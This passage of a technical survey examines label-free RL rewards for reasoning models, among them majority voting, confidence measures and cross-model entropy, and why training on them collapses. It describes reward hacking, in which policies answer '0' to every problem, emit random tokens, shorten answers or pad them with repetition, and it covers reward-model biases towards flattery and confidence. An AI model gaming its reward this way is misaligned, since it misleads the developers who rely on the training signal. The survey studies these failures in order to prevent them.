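| Sequence probability | product over t of p_t(y_t) |

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues proposed self-certainty as a reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.

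The four measures can differ on which policy is more confident. Suppose one policy gives the four tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The first is far more confident by entropy, where lower means more confident (0.17 against 0.71). But the second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08), because self-certainty depends on how firmly a policy rules tokens out, and the second policy gives two tokens only 0.1% each, while the first gives every token at least 1%.

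### Why a constant answer earns the most

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise. With many samples, the right answer wins the vote, so the average majority-vote reward is 0.6. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns a reward of 1, even though its accuracy is zero.

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues doesn't cover this reward, because a response's score depends on the policy's other responses. If one policy splits its answers 60/40 between A and B and another splits them 40/60, each earns 0.6, but an equal mixture of the two earns only 0.5. Under a fixed reward, the mixture would earn the average of the two policies' rewards, 0.6, and the proof relies on this averaging. The example above shows that this reward can be hacked without using the theorem, though, because it includes two policies that the reward ranks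 in the wrong order.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a policy can get the full majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Confidence rewards have the same weakness, because a policy that always produces the same text has zero entropy and a sequence probability of 1, whatever the text is.

Rewarding a model for agreement or confidence in its own answers avoids the errors of human raters who are hurried, flattered or badly informed, but it can also reward the model for giving the same answer to every problem. Few human evaluators would make this error, because a person comparing answers would soon notice the repetition.

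### Sharpening on a single question

He and colleagues calculate what majority-vote training does to one question. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. They apply the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference. The reward is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β):

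new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, three updates raise the majority answer's share from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. If it is wrong and the right answer starts at 0.35, the right answer's share falls to 0.21, 0.10 and then 0.04 over the same updates. He et al. call this sharpening because it moves probability towards what the model already favoured.

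Their theorem states that p approaches 1 under two assumptions:

- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every training step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to a full update.

The second assumption is needed because a real training step is much smaller than a full update. Each full update multiplies the other answers' share by a factor that approaches exp(−1/β), or 0.37 at β = 1. If each step covers only a tenth of the distance, the share shrinks by about 6% per step near the end. Responses that reach the majority answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another as in the original model.

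To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, while its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Ordinary runs use far fewer samples, which makes the first assumption less likely to hold. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one wins a vote among eight samples outright 26% of the time.

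The result also depends on updating the reference policy during training. If the penalty always compares the policy with the original model, as in standard RLHF, the share in the example with β = 1 stops rising at 0.64. This hardly matters in practice because the penalties are very weak. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and at that value a single full update takes the share to almost 1.

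The proof covers only the majority-vote reward. For most confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument that a more probable response gets a higher reward, which makes it more probable still. Self-certainty lacks this property, as the four-token example suggests, and they write that it needs a separate analysis.

Sharpening can raise accuracy considerably without teaching the policy anything new. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the policy's most common answer is right and it gives that answer 50% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong and it gives the right one 10% of the time. A single response is then right 34% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, the policy always gives the answer that was originally most common, so it is right 60% of the time. A developer could get the same accuracy without training by sampling many answers to each question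 from the original model and taking the most common one.

The theorem therefore predicts that accuracy will rise and then plateau. Accuracy can fall below the plateau only if the policy stops giving right answers that once had a majority, which the first assumption rules out. This loss can happen in practice because one network answers all the questions, so an update on one question changes the answers to others.

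### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by rewarding answers that matched the majority answer among 32 responses to each problem. They tested it on problems from the American school competitions AIME and AMC. With each of three training sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. For two of the sets, this matched the peak accuracy from training with gold labels. For the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, it was 75% of the final accuracy from training with gold labels.

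On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell while the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed policy wrote nearly random tokens and then the same final answer to almost every problem. A similar collapse appeared on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

He and colleagues found the same sequence in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Early in training, majority votes did as well as gold labels or better on three competition tests. Later the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. To find out whether poor settings were to blame, they varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five self-referential rewards. Nearly every setting eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable choices, collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes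 through the data. (Runs on very small sets of problems were an exception.)

The five rewards failed in three ways, and the formulas explain two of them:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers the reward. A two-token guess with probabilities of 50% each scores 0.25, while a careful solution of 100 tokens at 95% each scores 0.006.
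- **Repetition.** Token entropy and average log-probability are averages, so a policy can raise them by adding predictable text. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.3, another 900 tokens of repetition at 99.9% each raise the average to −0.03.

He et al. also trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

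The time to collapse varied widely between models. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels, so He and colleagues recommend using a short majority-vote run, which takes little compute, to choose which model to train. They describe this test as label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy, measured against gold labels, falls below 1%.

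### Why early gains prove little about the reward

A rise in accuracy may not mean that agreement or confidence indicates which answers are right. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. Training reinforced those mistakes, yet the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the inference directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The table shows the improvement after 300 steps of GRPO.

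| Reward | Responses that score 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each response with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in the expected box | 13.8 |

Majority voting gains 27.1 points over the untrained model and 5.7 points over random rewards. Only the comparison with random rewards separates the effect of the information in the votes from the other effects of training on this model.

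Part of that other effect comes from a change in the model's method. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to work out the answer in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

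It is less obvious why random rewards should favour code, since their average advantage is zero and the upward and downward updates ought to cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to GRPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a certain proportion of its previous value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The rule can therefore strengthen behaviours that are already common. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably but went up or down by chance from run to run. They made this clipping bias their main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes updates under random rewards as mostly changing the policy's entropy.

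Another possible explanation is that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, and reinforcement learning may only make the model recall the answers more readily. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiments with random and wrong rewards and attributes unreliable results to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question that goes from wrong to right during training as leaked, which would include questions the model solves only after switching to code.

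Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit the memory explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards and incorrect labels each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for gold labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions are more recent than the model's training data, the rewards other than gold labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. These figures are rough because each competition has so few questions.

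The uninformative rewards mostly failed on models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. TTRL also often failed to help outside the Qwen family. Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for all their experiments, so their findings may not hold for other models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outperform the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to think step by step, neither of which requires training.

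A result on a Llama model is better evidence for majority voting than the 27.1-point gain on Qwen, because random rewards rarely help Llama models. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.2% to 46.8% with majority votes, a gain of 7.6 points, and to 47.0% with gold labels.

### Taking the votes from somewhere else

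The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests, so holding back 1% of DAPO with gold labels was enough to choose a stopping point. That is only about 174 problems, but the method is then no longer label-free.

They also tried taking the votes once from the original model and keeping them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Answering "0" to everything no longer earns a high reward, because it is rewarded only on problems where the original model voted for 0. But the original model's wrong votes are fixed too, so a policy that matches every vote is only as accurate on the training problems as the votes are.

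*Co-rewarding* tests two less rigid arrangements. In version I, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each is the label for the other. In version II, the votes come from a teacher model whose weights are a running average of the policy's. At each step, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current policy early in training and about 0.01% by the end. Version III combines the two.

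The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Gold labels | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Token entropy | 79.4 | 76.6 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Version I (rephrasing) | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Version II (slow teacher) | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
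| Version III (both) | 81.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |

Rephrasing made little difference to the Qwen models, and version I still collapsed on this training set, though it was stable on an easier one. Rephrasing can only remove mistakes that depend on the wording, so a policy that answers "0" to both wordings still gets the full reward. It also uses a second, larger model.

The slow teacher helped more and stayed stable on both sets. It delays the feedback from the policy to its own reward, so a bad behavior must persist for a long time before it shows up in the teacher's votes. A fixed teacher did somewhat worse (78.0% against 80.6% for Qwen3-8B), so some updating was useful. Even with the delay, giving the same answer to every question still earns the most reward, and the runs may have been too short for the policy to reach that point. They lasted about 300 steps of 128 questions, or some 38,000 questions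 counting repeats. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 68,000.

In one case, version II beat gold labels by a wide margin. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% with version II and 87.2% with gold labels. But the untrained model scored only 27.8% on GSM8K, compared with 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500. The model could probably already solve most of the easy problems but failed to present the answers as the test required. If so, much of the gain on GSM8K comes from learning the format.

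### Giving doubtful votes less weight

The most common answer is less likely to be right when the vote is narrow. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in three ways. It treats every answer that occurs as a possible label and gives more weight to the common ones. If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, it lowers the advantage of every response, so that training discourages all of them. It also gives each question a fixed weight based on how much the original model's answers agreed.

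Suppose 16 responses split 8, 5 and 3 between answers A, B and C. Majority voting with GRPO gives responses with answer A an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If each answer instead serves as a label, weighted by its share of the responses, the combined advantages are +0.20 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.32 for C. Training still makes A more likely and the others less likely, but much more slowly, so a correct minority answer takes longer to disappear. The method itself uses a more flexible weighting than this example.

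Yu and colleagues trained two models on DAPO-14k and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems and two sets of mainly science questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, mathematics only | Qwen3-4B, all six tests | OctoThinker-8B, all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 | 38.0 | 14.2 |
| Gold labels | 49.0 | 51.4 | 39.6 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 51.0 | 35.8 |

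(The paper prints 19.2 for the untrained OctoThinker, a model derived from Llama, but its six scores average 14.2.)

RESTRAIN clearly outperformed TTRL, which collapsed after about 50 steps in the Qwen run. Yu and colleagues stress that RESTRAIN came within 0.4 points of training with gold labels on Qwen3-4B. The gap is that small only because RESTRAIN scored higher on the two science tests. On mathematics, the subject of the training problems, it was 2.9 points behind, and on OctoThinker it was 3.8 points behind overall.

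The weighting of answers contributed most. Without it, training collapsed and the Qwen average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. The penalty for scattered votes also helped, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers doubled its strength or applied it to votes in which up to 4 of 16 answers agreed. A developer with no gold labels could not measure these drops, so would have trouble finding the right settings.

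The penalty also doesn't make a constant answer less attractive. A policy that always answers "0" agrees with itself perfectly and never triggers the penalty, while a policy that is uncertain and tries several approaches does. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards responses whose intermediate steps already point towards their final answer. But if every response ends in "0", the steps have no rival answer to point to, so Zhang and colleagues' consistency score is also perfect. They add a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the answers varied, but this rewards unpredictability whether or not the policy is right.

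## Why wrong majority votes sometimes cancel out and sometimes take over

Training a model on its own majority votes sometimes makes it more accurate than those votes, which sharpening its answers to each question separately can't do. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in AIME 2024 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the most common answer was right 50.8% of the time. After majority-vote training on the same problems, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. Some of that gain may be recall, since random rewards also raise this model's score on AIME 2024. But He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong, but the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

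These results make sense if most of a vote's effect is on other questions, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They also argue that wrong votes do little harm as long as their errors have nothing in common.

### One update for many prompts

Training changes the model's weights once per batch. In Wilson and colleagues' main experiments, a batch has 256 prompts with 16 responses each. For each prompt, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction that raises the reward for that prompt fastest. It then adds up the gradients and moves the weights along the sum, so every gradient in the batch affects the answers to every prompt.

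A prompt's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in its output, with shares of 0.09% to 0.38% for two Qwen3 models trained on 64 to 128 prompts per batch and 0.83% for a Llama model trained on 64. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was wrong on 76 prompts. For 82% of those prompts, a small step along the majority-vote update would still have made correct answers more likely.

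Training on other prompts can therefore correct a wrong majority. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's most common answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on different problems, the most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

### How errors add up

Let G_gold be the sum of the gradients when gold labels supply the reward, and G_vote the sum when majority votes do. Wilson and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

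G_vote = (1 − s) × G_gold + E, where E is at right angles to G_gold.

The shrinkage, s, is the share of the gold update that is missing from the update based on votes. Its effect is roughly that of using a smaller step size. Only the misdirection, E, changes the update's direction.

Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, and with gold labels each prompt would move the weights 1 unit in the same direction, for a total of 100 units. The majority vote is wrong on 30 of the prompts, and each wrong vote adds an error of 1 unit at right angles to the gold direction. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. Their sum has a length of about √30, or 5.5 units, so the update points about 3 degrees away from the gold direction. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 30 units, and the update is about 17 degrees off.

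With 10,000 prompts and the same error rate, the gold signal adds up to 10,000 units, unrelated errors to 55, and errors in a common direction to 3,000. The gold signal grows in proportion to the batch size, while unrelated errors grow only as its square root, so they become negligible in a large enough batch. Errors in a common direction grow as fast as the gold signal, so the update stays 17 degrees off at any batch size.

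Real gradients agree much less than in this example, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. Wilson and colleagues measure coherence by the average cosine ρ between the gradients of different prompts. (A cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.) If a fraction ε of B prompts have wrong votes, and the errors are about as long as the gold gradients, then

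(length of E / length of G_gold)² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_error) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_gold).

For Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_gold was about 0.02 on prompts where the majority was right. At that value, with 100 prompts and 30 wrong votes, the misdirection is 0.32 times the gold update if the errors are unrelated and 0.47 times if their coherence is 0.04. With 10,000 prompts and the same 30% of votes wrong, the ratios are 0.04 and 0.42. A smaller share of wrong votes would lower all four ratios, but if the errors are coherent, a larger batch cannot remove the misdirection entirely unless that share is zero.

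Purely random mistakes do the least harm. If chance flips each reward of 0 or 1 with probability ε, a correct response scores 1 − ε on average and a wrong one scores ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update points in the same direction as it would with gold labels but is 40% as long.

### Measuring the errors

Wilson and colleagues computed the majority-vote update and the gold update from the same responses, for five models before any reinforcement learning. Even two gold updates from different prompts don't point the same way, so a cosine of 1 would be an unfair standard. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. They divided this cosine by the square root of the product of two others, the cosine between the two halves' gold updates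 and the cosine between their majority-vote updates. The result estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates would be in an unlimited batch.

| Model | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
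| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Sampling error can push the corrected values above 1. Every 95% interval includes 1, though for the Llama models the intervals run from about 0.92 or 0.94 to 1.07.

The comparison leaves out prompts on which gold labels give every response the same score (92 of 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base). If all 16 responses to a prompt are wrong, gold labels contribute nothing to the update, but a majority vote can still reinforce one of the wrong answers. The cosines are therefore weak evidence about errors on the questions that are hardest for the model.

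Wilson and colleagues scored one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in many ways to separate the rate of errors from their coherence. One method flipped a share of the rewards at random. Another flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest wrong ones.

| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | Coherence of errors (× 1,000) | Corrected cosine with gold |
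|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 48.5 | 0.90 |

With random errors in 31% of rewards, the update still pointed in the gold direction. Errors that followed a length rule put it 39 degrees off when only 10% of rewards were wrong, and at 31% it had turned far enough to point slightly away from gold. Majority-vote errors were about as incoherent as random flips, but they affected only 7.5% of responses here, so they were a weak test of the theory.

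In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by replacing some of the gold training labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that the false labels resembled wrong votes. With up to 30% false labels, test accuracy stayed close to normal in most of their seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at 70%, but Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% or more. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure coherence, so it isn't clear whether the Llama models' errors had more in common or whether those models had less to gain.

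### What this means for rewards learned from preferences

The off-the-shelf reward model in the table has a corrected cosine of 0.982, so its update points about 11 degrees away from the gold update. The part of its update perpendicular to the gold direction is roughly a fifth as long as the part along it. Wilson and colleagues attribute this error to the model giving higher scores to certain kinds of response, including confident ones, on every prompt.

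In RLHF, random and systematic labelling errors can lower accuracy by the same amount but affect training differently. A tired labeller's mistakes vary from one comparison to the next, so they tend to cancel when the policy trains on many prompts. A slight preference for length, confidence or flattery recurs on every prompt, so a larger batch won't remove it. A more accurate reward model sometimes trains a worse policy, and one possible reason is that its remaining errors are systematic.

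The 11-degree error is small, but it was measured for one reward model, on mathematics, before any training. It could grow as the policy learns to produce more of what the reward model overrates. Label-free rewards can have the same fault. Self-certainty favors confident answers on every problem, and its cosine with gold was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models, even after a correction for length. Majority votes did better because they differ from gold only where the majority is wrong, and those errors are usually largely unrelated from one problem to another.

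### Agreement at each step, divergence over a run

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same prompts. After 20 steps, the corrected cosine was still 1.00, and the misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24 of the gold update. At step 10, however, even two gold updates had a cosine of only about 0.27, and there was no reliable corrected cosine. They found the same dip in another run and cannot explain it.

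Training on gold labels produced a better model than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on gold labels. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts didn't clearly narrow the gap between the two methods at step 10, so unrelated errors within a batch are unlikely to be the cause.

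Errors may instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the vote errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The vote errors therefore tended slightly to point in the same direction, and their sum grew slightly faster than a sum of unrelated errors would. The effect is small and was measured over a short period.

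Fixed votes, taken once from the original model, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the gold update. The extra stability that Shafayat and colleagues got from fixed votes may therefore come with slower learning.

### Collapse appears when there are many problems

In the collapsed run by Shafayat and colleagues, the model ended almost every response with the same final answer. Rahman and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes. Accuracy rose for a while, but after 500 steps the policy was converging on a single output. Sharpening each question separately can't explain this, because each question would end at its own most common answer. Nor can unrelated errors, which wouldn't push every question toward the same answer.

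He and colleagues found a clue by varying the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes with between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward rose but stopped matching the gold labels. When they repeated the runs using three random seeds, training always collapsed with 512 problems and never with 32.

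This is the opposite of what one would expect from overfitting, since each of the 32 problems came up 600 times and each of the 16,384 only about once. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model supports this. After 600 steps, it was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This describes how the runs differ, but it doesn't explain why a general change in behaviour would move the model towards one answer.

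### How a shared bias grows

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. Imagine N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. Half lean towards + and half towards −. The policy answers + on problem i with probability σ(z_i), where

z_i = u_i + λ × v.

The number u_i is specific to problem i, v is shared by all the problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v could represent a habit of answering 0 or a preference for a certain answer format.

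Training samples three answers to a problem and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of +, the average push on z_i is

F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1).

If one problem is at 60% and another is at 40%, their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in v. If chance shifts both towards +, to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so v moves further towards +, which tilts both problems further in turn. But if two confident problems shift from 95% and 5% to 96% and 6%, the pushes are +0.035 and −0.050, and v moves back. In this model, problems amplify a shared bias when their confidence is below 79% and counteract it when their confidence is higher.

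Collapse is then a race. Each problem leaves the uncertain range as it sharpens, but it receives only 1/N of the training, so the time this takes grows in proportion to N. The shared bias collects pushes from all the problems, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give it longer to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(F_max / F_start)),

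where δ is the size of the first random imbalance, F_start is the push at the initial confidence, and F_max is the largest possible push, 0.096. Above N_c, every problem usually ends with the same answer. In Ding's simulations the numerator was about 2.64. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, F_start is 0.058 and the formula gives 514 problems, close to the 536 in the simulation. Doubling λ divides the number by about four. Raising the initial confidence to 75% increases it to roughly 10,000 by the formula and 8,740 in the simulation. If every problem starts above 79%, no number of problems leads to collapse.

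The similarity between 536 and the threshold that He and colleagues found is not evidence for the model, because Ding chose the value of λ. A better sign is that less certain language models collapsed sooner in He and colleagues' experiments. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the match between rewards and gold labels fell almost to zero by step 200, but it stayed above 80% in a version already fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

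The effect of group size, the number of answers sampled per problem, is less clear. In Ding's simulations, increasing it from three to sixteen raised the critical number from about 550 to 1,557. But He et al. saw collapse come sooner with 16 or 32 answers than with 8. Both findings can hold, since a larger group may speed up the race as well as raise the critical number, so sampling more answers is not necessarily safer.

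### Adding and removing the shared bias

Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model read six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. It was trained briefly with labels, then on majority votes alone.

One version of the network couldn't have a shared bias. It processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, so anything that raised both results equally cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a shared bias back, and at the higher strengths 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Since little else changed, this is strong evidence that the bias causes the collapse in this network. When an ordinary version was trained from its more weakly prepared starting point, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all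 six did with 512 or more.

The theory was much worse at predicting particular cases. Ding measured how strongly problems affected one another in each starting network and used this to forecast whether most runs would collapse. The forecasts were right for 71% of the settings, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. For one network the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some of the other networks, the links between problems changed a lot during training, which the forecasts didn't allow for. In this one they changed little, and Ding hasn't established why those runs collapsed. Ding didn't test any pretrained language model, so the critical number offers an explanation of the dataset-size effect but not a way to calculate a safe number of problems.

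### Whether the two accounts agree

Wilson et al. recommend fresh and varied prompts, and warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same ones. But He et al. got their stable runs by training on the same few problems hundreds of times, and in Ding's model, training collapses when the training set is large.

The advice conflicts less than it seems because it concerns different kinds of damage. Training repeatedly on 32 problems entrenches each wrong majority, but the harm stays mostly with those problems. Training on many problems keeps individual mistakes from becoming entrenched, but leaves more time for a shared mistake to grow. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, which may be too few to see this growth. Errors also nearly cancel at the start in Ding's model, so the low coherence Wilson and colleagues measured is compatible with a later collapse. The slight similarity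 between errors at different steps could be an early sign of collapse, though nine steps are far too few to tell.

In practice, the accounts differ most on batch size. A larger batch removes unrelated errors from a single update, but even a small imbalance can start a growing bias. When Ding increased the batch from 8 problems to 128, the critical number only rose from 355 to 765.

A study of exploration helps to separate these effects. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model a single problem with no links to any other. Exploration here means any extra term that keeps the policy's answers varied, such as a bonus for rare ones. With ten possible answers, a reward for agreement and a pull towards giving all ten equally often, they find three regimes:

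- If the strength of the pull is below 0.10, the policy always settles mainly on one answer.
- Between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on how concentrated the policy was at the start.
- Above 0.28, the answers always stay spread out.

A bonus for rare answers has a similar threshold, which depends on when GRPO adds the bonus. In groups of 16, the bonus needs a coefficient above 1/log 15, or about 0.37, if GRPO adds it before dividing by the group's standard deviation. The coefficient must be two to three times as large if GRPO adds the bonus after the division. The standard deviation shrinks as answers become more alike, so dividing by it enlarges the reward for agreement but not a bonus added afterwards.

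Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order. If a wrong answer leads the right one by 40% to 35%, it stays ahead. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues, who trace the repair of wrong majorities to other problems. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, an exploration bonus near the predicted strength prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples. However, single answers were right less often than without the bonus, because concentrating on the majority answer is also how majority-vote training improves them.

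A model of one isolated problem can therefore predict when the policy will lock onto one answer to that problem. It can't be used to test whether all the problems lock onto the same answer, and Hwang and Hwang count a problem as collapsed whenever 95% of its answers agree, regardless of what happens on other problems. Their results are compatible with both accounts but don't show how much each contributes. Finding out would require measuring the coherence of the vote errors during a run, from the first gains until after the collapse.

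Exploration should also slow the growth of a shared bias. Adding the pull towards equally likely answers to Ding's two-answer model at a strength of 0.1 raises the critical number of problems by about a quarter, if the amplification needed for collapse stays the same. A strength of 0.5 stops the bias from growing but also stops the sharpening.

Ding tried to avoid that drawback with a bonus for variety across problems, which still allows the model to settle on one answer for each problem. In the simulations, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, none of the 24 runs with a strong enough bonus ended with the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The bonus blocked the uniform bias, but another shared pattern replaced it, and the network confidently sorted the inputs into two balanced groups unrelated to the sums. A developer can detect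 identical answers without labels by counting them, but would need gold labels to detect this sorting error.

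## Rewarding what a second model finds likely

Rewards for agreement and confidence are based on the policy's own outputs. Gorbett and Shirazi use a second model instead. Their reward, Cross-Model Entropy (CME), is the log-probability that a fixed verifier model assigns to the policy's response. The verifier doesn't have to generate an answer or a judgment, and the method doesn't need a final answer to vote on, so it also works for open-ended requests.

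### From probabilities to advantages

The policy samples eight responses to a prompt. The verifier, usually from a different model family, processes each response once and computes a probability for every token in it. The reward for a token is

r_t = log V(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens),

where V is the verifier's probability and y_t is the token the policy chose. A token with a probability of 90% scores −0.1, and one with 1% scores −4.6. In an example from the paper, a thoughtful answer averages −0.6 per token and an empty tautology −3.4.

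Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the verifier's log-probabilities have to be divided among the policy's tokens by character. For example, the policy might write "unhappiness" as "un" and "happiness", while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness" and assigns them log-probabilities of −3.5 and −0.2. Two of the seven letters in "unhappi" belong to "un", so "un" gets two sevenths of −3.5, which is −1.0. "Happiness" gets the remaining −2.5 plus the −0.2 for "ness", which is −2.7. The total is −3.7 under either split.

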